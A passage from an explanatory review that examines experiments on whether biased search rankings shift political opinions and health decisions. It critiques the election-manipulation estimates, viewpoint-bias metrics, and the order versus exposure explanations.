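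Subtracting the control group's drift changes the result for each side but hardly affects the average across both, because the drift raises one side's result and lowers the other's by about the same amount. The ranking therefore contributed to the overall shifts in these experiments, which weren't just the result of people learning about an unfamiliar subject.

### From opinions to elections

Epstein and Robertson offer a formula for the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race:

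W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the proportion of voters who have internet access, u is the proportion of these online voters who are undecided, and VMP is manipulation power. In the paper's example, 80 per cent of voters are online, 10 per cent of these are undecided, and manipulation power is 25 per cent, so W is 2 per cent.

Zweig rejects the formula because manipulation power combines the effects of two opposite rankings. But the arithmetic works if the undecided voters start out evenly split. If 80 of 1,000 voters are online and undecided, with 40 leaning each way, a manipulation power of 25 per cent changes the split to 50 against 30. Ten people switching sides creates a lead of 20 votes, or 2 per cent of the electorate, because each switch adds a vote to one candidate and takes one from the other.

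The numbers that go into the formula are harder to defend. Epstein and Robertson argue that a manipulation power of at least 20 per cent should be fairly easy to reach in real elections, although they measured 10.6 per cent in India. They raise that figure to 19.8 per cent by leaving out 56 participants who had initially supported the candidate their ranking favoured and then abandoned him. They reason that a company with detailed profiles of its users would not send biased rankings to people likely to react against them.

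But the researchers could identify these 56 people only after seeing their final answers. In any group, some people change their minds in both directions for reasons unrelated to the ranking. The Indian totals imply that 133 people switched to the favoured candidate and 56 switched away from him. Counting only those who switched to him would make even random changes look like persuasion.

Epstein's often-quoted figure of 80 per cent comes from moderate Republicans in the large US experiment (Zweig mistakenly traces it to India). Zweig points out that researchers who examine enough subgroups will find a very high number in one of them by chance. Among conservative women in India, manipulation power was minus 11.8 per cent, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

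Biased rankings seem to sway people much less when they know more about the candidates. In the large US experiment, manipulation power was 38.7 per cent among people with little familiarity and 19.3 per cent among the few who reported more. Participants had read two short biographies of foreign politicians and had no stake in the outcome, so almost any further information could have swayed them. Undecided voters in their own country's election may also know little about the candidates, but they have usually heard something about them and have more reason to care.

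The Indian experiment is the best evidence against this objection, because it used real voters in the middle of a campaign and their votes still moved in the expected direction. It had no neutral group, but people whose ranking favoured one candidate can be compared with those whose ranking favoured a rival. Gandhi's support rose by 4.1 percentage points among people whose ranking favoured him and fell by 0.6 points among everyone else. Kejriwal gained 2.3 points in his own group and lost 2.3 elsewhere, and Modi gained 4.2 and lost 2.4. These gaps of about 5 to 7 points would probably be smaller if the comparison group had seen a neutral ranking.

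If manipulation power is 10.6 per cent, 60 per cent of voters are online and 10 per cent of those are undecided, the formula gives a margin of about 0.6 per cent. That is more than the 0.24 per cent margin that Epstein and Robertson report for Australia's 2010 election. However, the formula assumes that every undecided voter with internet access sees the biased results. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?*, a sceptical commentary on the Indian experiment, notes that some voters don't use search engines to learn about candidates, and that the effect may not be equally strong for all who do. If only half of the undecided voters with internet access searched for information about candidates, the margin would halve.

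After reading the biographies, participants also had only one source of information. Real voters hear from newspapers, campaigns and friends before and after they search. Epstein and Robertson answer that these other influences compete with one another, whereas a dominant search engine has no rival to offset its bias. They add that people can resist a campaign advertisement because they recognise it as one. Both points could justify worrying about search engines even if each search has a modest effect, but neither shows how much of the effect would remain in a real campaign.

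The experiments used extremely biased rankings. Without a mask, the 30 pages appeared in the most one-sided order possible, and even with a mask, five of the first six links favoured the same candidate. None of the experiments systematically varied the strength of the bias, so they cannot show what effect a slight bias would have.

Participants gave their final answers immediately after searching, so the effect may be temporary, as the 2015 paper concedes. The paper speculates that repeated exposure would make the new preferences stable and stronger. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested part of this idea with data from May 2016. Their participants were Americans who knew Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump well but had not yet decided how to vote in that year's presidential election.

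Among participants who searched once, manipulation power was 11.5 per cent, close to the Indian result. A separate group searched three times, with some new pages each time, and manipulation power rose from 14.3 per cent after the first search to 20.2 after the second and 22.6 after the third. Epstein and colleagues call the effect additive, but the third search added less than the second. On the 11-point scale, people had moved 0.40 points towards the favoured candidate after one search, 0.58 after two and 0.60 after three. The researchers acknowledge that their findings don't show how long the shifts last.

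Whether a biased ranking could change votes is a separate question from whether any search engine has tried to change them. According to *Search Engine Agendas* in Communications of the ACM, Epstein admitted after the 2015 paper that there was no evidence that any company had manipulated election-related rankings. Google called the idea a conspiracy theory and said it had never re-ranked results to manipulate users' sentiment.

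Epstein later collected search results from 95 people before the 2016 election, 21 of them undecided, and paid online workers to judge whether the results were biased. He estimated that bias in Clinton's favour could have shifted at least 2.6 million votes. For *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*, a PolitiFact fact-check, Kruzel (2019) asked outside researchers about the estimate. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies algorithms and the news, said that the paper didn't give enough information to judge how Epstein had calculated the number of votes from the search results. Epstein told Kruzel that he had never said Google manipulated the election deliberately. The experiments can't show how Google's actual results affected votes, because the researchers created the rankings themselves.

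### Order or one-sided reading?

The rankings clearly changed opinions, but the design leaves two explanations open. All participants had access to the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. Epstein and colleagues attribute the influence largely to order effects.

But hardly anyone in these experiments could have read everything. A participant who opened only the first four results would see four pages favouring Gillard under the pro-Gillard ranking without a mask, four favouring Abbott under the pro-Abbott ranking, and two favouring each in the control group. These participants would have read different material, so an exposure effect could explain the shifts just as well.

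The control group doesn't help separate the two explanations, because alternating the results changes both the order and the mix of pages near the top. Comparing participants who happened to read a balanced selection wouldn't be enough either, because they chose what to open, and people who seek out both sides may also be harder to persuade.

Like Pan and colleagues, Epstein thinks people learn from experience to trust high-ranking results. He adds that most searches are for simple facts, and that the habit carries over to questions with no single answer. As evidence, he describes an experiment in which biased political results had less influence on participants who had first used a search engine that put the answers to simple questions in random places. This suggests that trust in the ranking matters, but participants who had stopped trusting the top results may have looked further down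 and read more from the other side.

Some evidence suggests that biased rankings shift opinions only when people read the pages. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) describes an experiment in which people saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order. The ranking's bias helped predict how far opinions shifted only among people who clicked through to the articles, but these people may have differed from those who didn't click. Draws and colleagues tested order more directly, and their results suggest that order effects may not cause the shifts. Their exploratory analyses lend some support to exposure as the cause.

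## Balanced results in a biased order

In 2021, Draws and colleagues gave people ten search results on a debated topic, five on each side, and varied only the order. People in Epstein's studies might have changed their views because they read mostly one side. Draws and colleagues wanted to rule that out with a balanced page, so that any remaining shift would suggest that the order itself had an effect.

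The researchers first asked 100 people about 18 topics from ProCon, a website that collects arguments on controversial questions. They kept the five topics on which most people had mild opinions and neither side clearly dominated: whether social networking sites are good for society, whether zoos should exist, whether mobile phone radiation is safe, whether bottled water should be banned and whether obesity is a disease. For each topic, at least three online workers rated each of 56 Bing results from −3 (strongly opposing) to +3 (strongly supporting), and the researchers used the median rating. Every list of ten results contained three rated −2, two rated −1, two rated +1 and three rated +2.

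Each of the 364 participants got a topic on which they had somewhat agreed, somewhat disagreed, or neither agreed nor disagreed. They imagined that the government wanted their informed opinion, picked a query, which did not affect the results, and explored the results page for at least two minutes. Then they gave their opinion again.

### How to score an order

Viewpoint ranking bias is the degree to which a ranking places one side of an issue above the other. Draws and colleagues measured it with three metrics, which all compare the results down to successive points in the list with the list as a whole. In an unbiased ranking where half the results oppose zoos, about half of the top two, top four and top six should oppose them.

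Two of the metrics come from research on fairness in rankings, such as whether a job site ranks men above women. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, adapted them to viewpoints. The normalised discounted difference is

nDD = (1/Z) × Σ |pᵢ − p| / log₂(i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the share of opposing results among the first i, p is their share of the whole list, and the sum runs over all ranks. Dividing by the logarithm gives the top of the page more weight, so the comparison at rank 1 counts in full, the one at rank 3 counts half and the one at rank 10 less than a third. Z is the total for the most lopsided order possible, so the highest score is 1.

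The Kullback-Leibler version replaces the difference |pᵢ − p| with a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

pᵢ log(pᵢ / p) + (1 − pᵢ) log((1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p))

The Kullback-Leibler measure gives small imbalances very little weight. If a list is evenly split overall but 60 per cent of its top results are opposing, the plain difference is a fifth of what it would be if all the top results were opposing, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence is only about 3 per cent. In simulations with artificial rankings, the plain difference was better at telling mild biases apart, and the Kullback-Leibler version was better with severe ones.

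Unlike the first two metrics, the third distinguishes a result rated −1 from one rated −2. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues developed it in *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017) for political searches on Twitter, where results might favour a party because most of the matching tweets do, or because the ranking puts tweets that favour it at the top. The input bias is the average score of all matching items. To calculate the output bias, they take the score of the first result, the average of the first two, the average of the first three and so on, and then average these values. Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias.

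The table shows the running means for two of the orders in the 2021 study.

| Rank | Extreme order | Running mean | Little-bias order | Running mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2.00 | −1 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.00 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −2 | −2.00 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.75 | −2 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −1 | −1.60 | −1 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 1 | −1.17 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.86 | −2 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.50 | 2 | 0.13 |
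| 9 | 2 | −0.22 | −2 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 |

The running means average −1.21 in the extreme order and almost exactly 0 in the little-bias order. The ten scores cancel out, so the input bias is 0 in both orders and these averages are also the ranking biases. The first result counts about 29 times as much as the last, since it is included in all ten running means and the last is included in only one. Draws and colleagues also applied the logarithmic discount to this metric.

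They then added up the three metrics for every possible order of the ten results. The order with the lowest total became the little-bias condition, and the one with the highest total became the extreme condition. For the moderate condition, they chose an order whose total was close to the average, which makes it about as lopsided as a typical random shuffle. Its ranking bias, without the extra discount, is −0.60. Half of the lists favoured the opposing side, as in the table, and half were mirror images that favoured the supporting side.

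The order with "little bias" still has a normalised discounted difference of about 0.39. This is the lowest possible score for ten evenly split results, because whichever result comes first must favour one side.

Real results pages often lean one way too. *Understanding Viewpoint Biases in Web Search Results* (Draws, 2023) examined 30 lists from two search engines, on atheism, intellectual property rights and school uniforms. Draws measured their bias with a newer metric that also considers the kinds of reasons each result gives. Of the 30 lists, 26 leaned towards the supporting side, and neutral queries often produced lists as biased as those from one-sided queries. Because the newer metric has a different scale, we can't tell from these scores how often real results are as lopsided as the extreme order.

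### No difference in the amount of change

After searching, 70 per cent of participants had moved by at least one point on the seven-point scale, and the average movement was 1.06 points. The study had no group that skipped the search, so it can't show how much of this movement the search caused.

The order made no detectable difference to the amount of change. The test statistic F, which is close to 1 when groups differ only by chance, was 1.67, with a p-value of 0.19. The Bayes factor was 8.56 in favour of no effect, which counts as moderate evidence. In the extreme order, the first five results all took the same side, but people who saw it rated the page as no less diverse than others did, with a Bayes factor of 31 for that finding.

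Draws and colleagues concluded that order effects are unlikely to explain Epstein's results, at least among people with mild opinions. This depends heavily on how they measured changes in opinion.

### Why absolute change can hide a shift

The researchers preregistered an analysis of signed change, in which a move towards supporting zoos counts as positive and a move against them as negative. They switched to absolute change, which ignores direction, and disclosed this in a footnote. The switch was justified because half of the pages favoured each side, so if everyone had moved one point towards the side their page favoured, the signed changes would have averaged zero.

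But absolute change has a similar flaw. Suppose four people see the little-bias page, and two become more favourable to zoos while two become less favourable. If the same four people had instead seen an extreme page favouring zoos, all four would have become more favourable.

| Participant | Change after the little-bias page | Change after the extreme page |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | +1 |
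| Carla | −1 | +1 |
| Dev | −1 | +1 |
| Average signed change | 0 | +1 |
| Average absolute change | 1 | 1 |

The extreme page has changed the outcome for half of the group, yet the average absolute change is the same. The researchers could have avoided both problems by counting moves towards the side the page favoured as positive and moves away from it as negative.

Measuring absolute rather than signed changes makes a shift towards one side much harder to detect. Signed changes in the study had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If their distribution was roughly bell-shaped, a result order that pushed everyone a third of a point towards the favoured side would have raised the average absolute change by only about 0.03 points.

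The sample size doesn't make up for this. The researchers planned for an effect size f of 0.25. With the spread they observed, that corresponds to an average absolute change about half a point larger in the extreme condition than in the little-bias one. Assuming the same bell-shaped distribution, an order would have to move people about one and a half points towards the favoured side to produce that gap. The Bayes factor is therefore decent evidence that people changed their minds by similar amounts under all three orders, but very little evidence about whether they moved in the direction of the ranking.

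The paper's exploratory analyses do cover direction. The table gives the average signed changes and the share of opened results that were supporting.

| Order | Change, supporting side on top | Change, opposing side on top | Gap | Supporting share of clicks, supporting side on top | Supporting share of clicks, opposing side on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little bias | +0.13 | +0.11 | 0.02 | 53% | 49% |
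| Moderate bias | +0.21 | +0.04 | 0.17 | 66% | 44% |
| Extreme bias | +0.50 | −0.17 | 0.67 | 74% | 32% |

The gap grows as the order becomes more biased. In the extreme condition it is about half a standard deviation (p = 0.01). All these people saw the same mix of viewpoints, so this comparison suggests that the ranking did influence opinions, contrary to the paper's main result.

This result is still only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned the test and its p-value would have missed the stricter threshold of 0.006 that they set for their nine planned hypotheses. The gaps are also imprecise, because each comparison had only about 60 people on each side. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads shows that even the difference between the extreme gap and the little-bias gap could be due to chance.

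### Reading first or reading more?

If the extreme order did change people's views, it may have done so by changing which results they opened, rather than through an order effect. Participants opened only 2.3 results on average, so they didn't read an even mix of the two sides, although the page contained one. In the extreme condition, 74 per cent of the results they opened were supporting when the supporting side was on top, compared with 32 per cent when the opposing side was on top.

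An exposure effect could therefore explain the gap. Across the study, people who opened a larger share of supporting results became more supportive, with a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If this correlation were entirely causal, the difference in what people read on the two extreme pages would produce a gap of about 0.55 points, most of the observed 0.67.

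However, people chose what to open, so the correlation may not be causal. Someone partly persuaded by a headline may then open similar results. Draws and colleagues checked for confirmation bias and found that people who initially leaned towards one side did not open more results from that side. But they had recruited only people with mild opinions, who had less reason to look for confirmation.

The researchers also tested the 77 participants who had opened equal numbers of supporting and opposing results, and found no significant order effect on their opinions (p = 0.85). This only weakly supports the exposure explanation. With 77 people, the test could reliably detect only a difference of more than 0.6 standard deviations, and some of them had seen the little-bias order, which had hardly any ranking bias to respond to.

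Other features of the study make its findings hard to apply to ordinary searches. About 55 per cent of participants opened the first result and about 15 per cent the sixth, and the share stayed near that level down to the tenth, whereas in earlier studies it fell to about 3 per cent by the tenth. Draws and colleagues see this weak position bias as an advantage, since people who look over the whole page have more chance to show an order effect. But participants probably also read a more balanced selection than people normally would. The two-minute minimum may have contributed, because it kept people on the page who might otherwise have read one article and left. On the other hand, 36 per cent of participants clicked a button for more results, which did nothing, whereas outside the laboratory they could have read on.

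Participants were also spread very unevenly across topics, because they could only be given a topic on which they had a mild opinion. Of the 364 people, 209 answered the question about obesity and only nine the one about zoos, or about three for each order. The study found no sign that the effect of order varied by topic, but with so few people it had little chance of detecting a difference for zoos. Its averages mostly reflect the obesity question, whose answer depends partly on how one defines a disease.

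### People who already have an opinion

In *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024) included people with strong opinions. They asked 255 participants to imagine preparing for a debate with colleagues on either whether abortion should be legal or whether obesity is a disease. Before searching, participants stated their opinion and answered 15 true-or-false questions about the topic.

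On the biased pages, the first six results either all agreed with the participant or all disagreed, and were followed by two neutral results and two from the other side. Balanced pages alternated between the sides. The biased pages therefore had a majority viewpoint, which should have made an exposure effect easier to find. Draws and colleagues had deliberately avoided such a majority.

The ranking had a large effect on clicks. When the top results agreed with participants, 72 per cent of the results they opened were on their own side, compared with 60 per cent on the balanced page and 28 per cent when the top results disagreed with them. In that last case, the only results on their side were in ninth and tenth place, so some people must have looked for them. People with strong opinions and people who knew little about the topic had the strongest preference for results they agreed with. Each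 group chose their own side 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for people with weak opinions and 46 per cent for the most knowledgeable.

Opinions, however, did not follow the ranking. Rieger and colleagues analysed both signed and absolute change, which avoids the problem with the 2021 measure. Signed change, meaning how much firmer or less firm people became in their original opinion, had a correlation of −0.06 with the ranking. A pull towards the favoured side would have made the correlation positive. With 176 people in that analysis, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.09, so any average pull was probably small. Only 4 per cent of people switched sides when the top results disagreed with them, compared with 12 per cent when the top results agreed. Persuasion would produce the opposite pattern, but these percentages represent only roughly three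 and nine people.

These results also weaken the evidence for exposure effects. People who opened more results on their own side tended to become firmer in their opinion, with a correlation of 0.30, close to the one in the 2021 study. If reading those results had caused this, people whom the ranking steered towards their own side should have become firmer too. But the ranking shifted the share of such results by 44 percentage points with no visible effect on opinions. More likely, people who are set in their views both choose results that agree with them and keep their views. This may also explain part of the correlation that Draws and colleagues found.

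The two studies are compatible if exposure mainly moves people with mild opinions. In Rieger's study, the average absolute change was 0.79 points for people with weak opinions, 0.65 for moderate ones and only 0.08 for strong ones. The scale exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because someone who already strongly agrees cannot report becoming firmer. The best test would use people with no opinion, but only 13 undecided participants saw a biased page. Four adopted the majority view, four the minority view, and five stayed undecided.

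Prior knowledge affected opinions less clearly than it affected clicks. More knowledgeable people were slightly more likely to become firmer in their opinions, and the ranking's effect on how much opinions changed in either direction appeared to depend on knowledge (p = 0.03). Rieger and colleagues ran many such tests, set no threshold for significance and present the study as exploratory. The task may also have mattered, since people collecting arguments for a debate may read the other side to rebut it.

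Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, came closer to repeating the 2021 test. They reused its extreme and little-bias orders and three of its topics, and added immigration, gun control and abortion. They measured signed change in 483 people. About half searched before listening to an AI-generated podcast on the same topic, and the others listened first.

Among those who searched first, opinions did not move towards the favoured side. Compared with people who saw the little-bias order, those who saw the supporting side on top became 0.16 points less supportive, and those who saw the opposing side on top became 0.35 points more supportive. Both differences could easily be due to chance, but they do not support the gap in the 2021 data. However, the study did not select people with mild opinions, and its pages also carried an AI overview of all ten sources, from which people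 may have learned about both sides whatever the order of the links. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that such summaries do affect opinions, slightly more at the top of a page than in the middle.

The podcasts had a more visible effect. Some concentrated on one side's sources, and others balanced the two sides. Among people who listened first, a supporting podcast made opinions 0.64 points more favourable than a balanced one did (p = 0.04). An opposing podcast made them 0.44 points less favourable, but that difference was not statistically significant. Listeners can't skip to the other side's articles the way people using a biased results page can. The podcasts also differed from the pages in format and tone, so the comparison can't show that one-sided content alone made the difference.

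None of the search experiments controlled what people read. A cleaner test would assign people articles to read. It would isolate an order effect by changing only the sequence, and an exposure effect by changing only the mix of articles.

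## Health searches with a known correct answer

When a question about a medical treatment has a known correct answer, usually taken from a Cochrane review, researchers can count how many people a results page misleads. They control which web pages each participant sees and compare the error rates. Other teams have since used such questions to test answer boxes above the links and, in 2026, a search copilot.

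*The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People’s Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) begins with the case of Wei Zexi, a Chinese student with cancer. His family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan on an experimental treatment at a hospital he had found through the search engine Baidu, apparently from an advertisement. The treatment did not help, and he died in 2016, aged 21.

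### Eight results against two

In Pogacar and colleagues' experiment, 60 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada each judged ten treatments. Five work, such as melatonin for jet lag, and five do not, such as cinnamon for diabetes. The students could answer that a treatment helps, that it does not help or that the evidence is inconclusive.

The students judged two of the ten treatments without any search results. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten results that they could open, but they could not enter their own queries. Half of these pages had eight correct results and two incorrect ones, and the other half had the reverse. The first correct result was at either rank 1 or rank 3, and the order was otherwise random. Every student experienced every condition, and the researchers rotated the treatments among the conditions.

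| Results shown | Rank of first correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly incorrect | 3 | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly incorrect | 1 | 23% | 35% |
| None | – | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly correct | 3 | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly correct | 1 | 70% | 6% |

A decision counted as harmful if it was the opposite of the truth, such as deciding that cinnamon helps diabetes. "Inconclusive" always counted as incorrect but never as harmful. Since "inconclusive" is a reasonable answer when ten sources disagree, harmful decisions are a better measure of how many people the page misled. Their share rose from 20 per cent without a search to an average of 38 per cent on the misleading pages, even though each of those pages had two correct results, one of them always in the top three.

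The mix of correct and incorrect results mattered much more than the rank of the first correct one. Overall accuracy was 23 per cent on the mostly incorrect pages and 65 per cent on the mostly correct ones. Moving the first correct result from third place to first made no difference to accuracy on the mostly incorrect pages and added 11 percentage points on the mostly correct ones. Rank had no statistically significant effect on correct decisions (p = 0.16) or harmful ones (p = 0.06). The comparison is biased towards the mix, however, because the researchers changed the mix drastically but moved the first correct result by only two places.

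Even this small move changed what people read. Students opened an average of 1.07 incorrect documents when two incorrect results came first on a page of mostly correct results, compared with 0.62 when a correct result came first. Any effect of rank could therefore come from exposure to different documents, as in the experiments on elections and debated topics.

Familiarity with a treatment seemed to offer some protection. On misleading pages, students who said they were at least quite familiar with the treatment were right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others (p = 0.04). But even the students familiar with the treatment did no better than students did without searching (43 per cent).

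Pogacar and colleagues did not ask participants for an opinion before the search, because anyone who later changed their answer would have to admit to the experimenter that the first one was wrong. The experiment therefore can't show who changed their mind, only how accuracy differed between conditions.

### Modelling how beliefs change

Annie Lau and Enrico Coiera, at the University of New South Wales in Australia, asked participants for an answer before they searched. They modelled the effect of the search with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds a person gives to an answer by a likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly a piece of evidence favours that answer. Suppose a nurse thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. A document with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. A second document with a ratio of one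 half lowers them to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent.

The result is the same whichever document the nurse reads first, so this simple model has no order effect. In *A Bayesian model that predicts the impact of Web searching*, Lau and Coiera (2006) tested versions of it with and without factors for biases, including anchoring, primacy and recency, on 75 clinicians who had used a search engine to answer medical questions. The best version, which included the bias factors and an estimate of how willing people were to change their minds on each question, predicted 73.3 per cent of the clinicians' answers.

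That figure is not much better than someone would get by always guessing "right", since 62.5 per cent of searches in a later analysis of the same clinicians ended in a right answer.

For that analysis, Lau and Coiera (2007), in *Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?*, calculated a likelihood ratio for each document from the answers of the people who had opened it:

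likelihood ratio = P(opened the document | right answer) / P(opened the document | wrong answer)

If people opened a document in 60 per cent of the searches that ended in a right answer and 20 per cent of those that ended in a wrong one, the document's ratio is 3. The researchers treated documents with a ratio above 1 as suggesting the right answer and those below 1 as suggesting the wrong one. To avoid circularity, they analysed each person using ratios calculated from other people's searches.

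They also ran a new experiment with 227 undergraduates, who answered questions such as whether vitamin C prevents colds. A general practitioner and two public health academics helped agree on the correct answers, so the standard was expert opinion rather than a Cochrane review. Both groups answered the questions before and after searching freely.

| Answer before searching | Clinicians right afterwards | Students right afterwards |
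|---|---|---|
| Right | 78% (104 of 134) | 94% (181 of 192) |
| Wrong | 55% (146 of 266) | 62% (69 of 111) |

Searching raised the share of right answers from 34 to 63 per cent among clinicians and from 63 to 83 per cent among students. But people who started with a wrong answer were much more likely to finish with one. Lau and Coiera call this anchoring, meaning the pull of a person's own earlier belief rather than of a value shown on the page.

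It is doubtful that this difference is a bias. The test assumes that people who read similar evidence should be equally likely to end up right, whatever they believed before. Bayes' rule does not require this, because the final odds depend on the starting odds as well as the evidence. A doctor with good reasons for an answer should not drop it after reading one contrary web page. People who knew the answer beforehand may also have been better at judging the documents.

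Lau and Coiera looked for order effects by checking how often people's final answers agreed with the answer that a document suggested. Among students, agreement was 92 per cent for the first document opened, 90 per cent for those in the middle and 84 per cent for the last (p = 0.026), which suggests a primacy effect. Among clinicians, the figures were 75, 73 and 74 per cent, with no sign of an order effect.

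They also tested whether the time spent on a document influenced answers, and called this an exposure effect. Students' answers agreed most often with documents they had read for a medium length of time, at 93 per cent, against 88 per cent for the longest and 82 per cent for the shortest. The clinicians again showed no significant difference. Reading time is hard to interpret, since people may linger on a page because it convinces them or because they can't follow it.

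### Two redesigned interfaces

In the doctoral thesis *The impact of cognitive biases on information searching and decision making*, Lau (2006) tested changes to the search interface that might reduce these biases. One version had a tool for keeping documents, intended to counter order effects. Another had a tool for marking documents as for or against an answer, intended to counter anchoring.

Among students who used the keeping tool, the order effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.34), but their accuracy did not significantly improve (p = 0.23). This is weak evidence that the tool worked. The original order effect was small (16 more agreements for the first document than for the last in 185 searches), so it could easily have disappeared by chance. Directly comparing the size of the effect in the two interfaces would be more convincing than finding it significant in one and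 not the other.

With the for-and-against tool, students' earlier answers still strongly predicted their final ones (p < 0.001), but the proportion of initially wrong students who ended up right was 10.3 per cent higher (p = 0.10). If that improvement is real, this tool is the more useful of the two, although it did not remove the bias it was meant to correct.

### Does the first document or the last weigh more?

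Azzopardi's review describes conflicting findings about the effect of order in health searches. It lists the studies by Lau and Coiera and by Pogacar and colleagues as evidence that the first result has the most influence. In *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) concluded that the last document has more influence than the first. They reanalysed the clicks of the 60 Waterloo students, so the conflicting findings come from some of the same participants.

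Abualsaud and Smucker compared decisions according to whether the first or last document a student opened was correct.

| Results shown | Document | Correct decisions if the document was correct | Correct decisions if it was incorrect | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | First opened | 71% | 62% | 9 |
| Mostly correct | Last opened | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Mostly incorrect | First opened | 29% | 21% | 8 |
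| Mostly incorrect | Last opened | 41% | 18% | 23 |

The gap is larger for the last document on both kinds of page, but by a rough calculation, only the 23-point gap is clearly bigger than chance would produce.

In some searches, students opened exactly one correct and one incorrect document. They made the right decision in 9 of 16 searches when they opened the correct document last, and in 5 of 18 when they opened it first. However, at least 13 of those 18 searches took place on mostly incorrect results pages, compared with about half of the 16, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order. The results page influenced decisions even when students opened nothing. Those who saw only the titles and summaries were right 45 per cent of the time on mostly correct pages and 14 per cent on mostly incorrect ones. Abualsaud and Smucker acknowledge that the page's influence exaggerates the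 apparent effect of the click sequences.

A more serious problem is that the students decided when to stop. Someone who opens a convincing document, or one that confirms what they already believe, has little reason to open another. The last document would then agree with the final decision even if being last gave it no extra influence. Abualsaud and Smucker raise the possibility that prior beliefs explain their result, but could not check because nobody had recorded those beliefs.

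The Australian students also chose which documents to open. They had just stated an answer, so they may have begun with a document that seemed likely to support it. This could explain why early documents matched final answers in that study and not in the Waterloo data, but neither study tested this explanation.

The two studies also judged documents differently. The Waterloo researchers compared what each document stated with the Cochrane review. In the Australian study, a document could get a high likelihood ratio simply because well-informed students tended to choose it.

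Azzopardi's suggestion that recency takes over when people examine many results does not explain the conflict, because people in both studies opened a little under four documents on average in the searches used to examine order.

Neither study assigned the reading order at random, so neither is good evidence for primacy or recency. The only randomised evidence comes from the ranks in the original Waterloo experiment. It slightly favours the top of the page, but the difference could be due to chance or to which documents people opened.

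### The tilt towards "it helps"

Half of the treatments in the Waterloo experiment worked and half did not. Students made 120 decisions without search results, and they called the treatment helpful in 45 of them and unhelpful in 31. The table uses the published results for each treatment to compare accuracy on treatments that worked and those that did not.

| Correct answer | No results | Mostly incorrect results | Mostly correct results |
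|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment helps | 48% | 37% | 73% |
| Treatment does not help | 38% | 10% | 56% |

Misleading pages lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points when they promoted useless treatments and by 12 when they dismissed effective ones. That difference could be due to chance, because students made only 60 decisions without search results for each kind of treatment. In the most extreme case, cinnamon, none of the 24 students who saw mostly incorrect results answered correctly. Only 9 of the 24 who saw mostly correct results did, a lower rate than the 6 of 12 who saw no results.

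The two kinds of misleading page may not have been equally persuasive. For some treatments, Pogacar and colleagues had trouble finding eight documents stating that the treatment was unhelpful, so they included documents that only listed side effects or possible harm.

This difficulty reflects a bias in online health information towards reports that treatments help. Ryen White and Ahmed Hassan, whose figures Pogacar and colleagues cite, examined the top ten results of a major search engine for queries about medical treatments. On average, about 81 per cent of the results reported that the treatment helped, 12 per cent were inconclusive and 7 per cent reported that it did not help.

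Query wording contributes to the tilt toward positive results. *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search* (White and Horvitz, 2015) cites earlier findings that words such as "can" and "help" make the results more positive. Someone who types "does aloe vera cure cancer?" may hope that it does, or, as Azzopardi suggests, may have learned that search engines handle plain keywords well and negative wording badly. People may also open mostly positive pages because the engine returns few others.

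White and Horvitz tested this last explanation. They gave online workers questions about treatments covered by Cochrane reviews and recorded their beliefs and confidence before, during and after each search. The workers favoured information that agreed with their prior beliefs, even when the researchers removed the positive tilt in the number and ranking of the results. One-sided pages therefore don't seem to fully explain confirmation bias. The workers were also overconfident, which affected how much they revised their beliefs.

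*Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, an earlier study by White, found that searching for answers to medical questions, such as whether congestive heart failure is a heart attack, changed people's beliefs only slightly. Roughly as many of the questions had the answer "yes" as "no". Pogacar and colleagues describe another of White's experiments, in which all the results giving the more common answer came before those giving the other. When the page favoured the correct answer, people were right up to 74.9 per cent of the time if that answer was "yes", but at most 63.1 per cent if it was "no".

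It is therefore difficult to attribute a searcher's error to the ranking. Someone who wrongly concludes that cinnamon treats diabetes may have believed it already, worded the query as if it were true, or preferred pages that reported a benefit. The web may also contain few pages that give the right answer. In their study of political searches on Twitter, Kulshrestha's team separated bias in the matching content from bias added by the ranking, and the same distinction applies here. If eight in ten of all matching pages report that cinnamon helps, and so do eight of the top ten results, the ranking has not increased the share of positive pages.

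The Waterloo experiment shows that a page with a misleading mix of results causes errors, but not that a search engine's ranking created the mix. To test the ranking, an experimenter would have to compare the engine's top ten results with ten pages drawn at random, using the same query and stock of pages. Even that comparison would not fully separate the engine's effect from that of its users, because clicks on pages that repeat a popular misconception can feed back into the ranking, as White and Horvitz point out.

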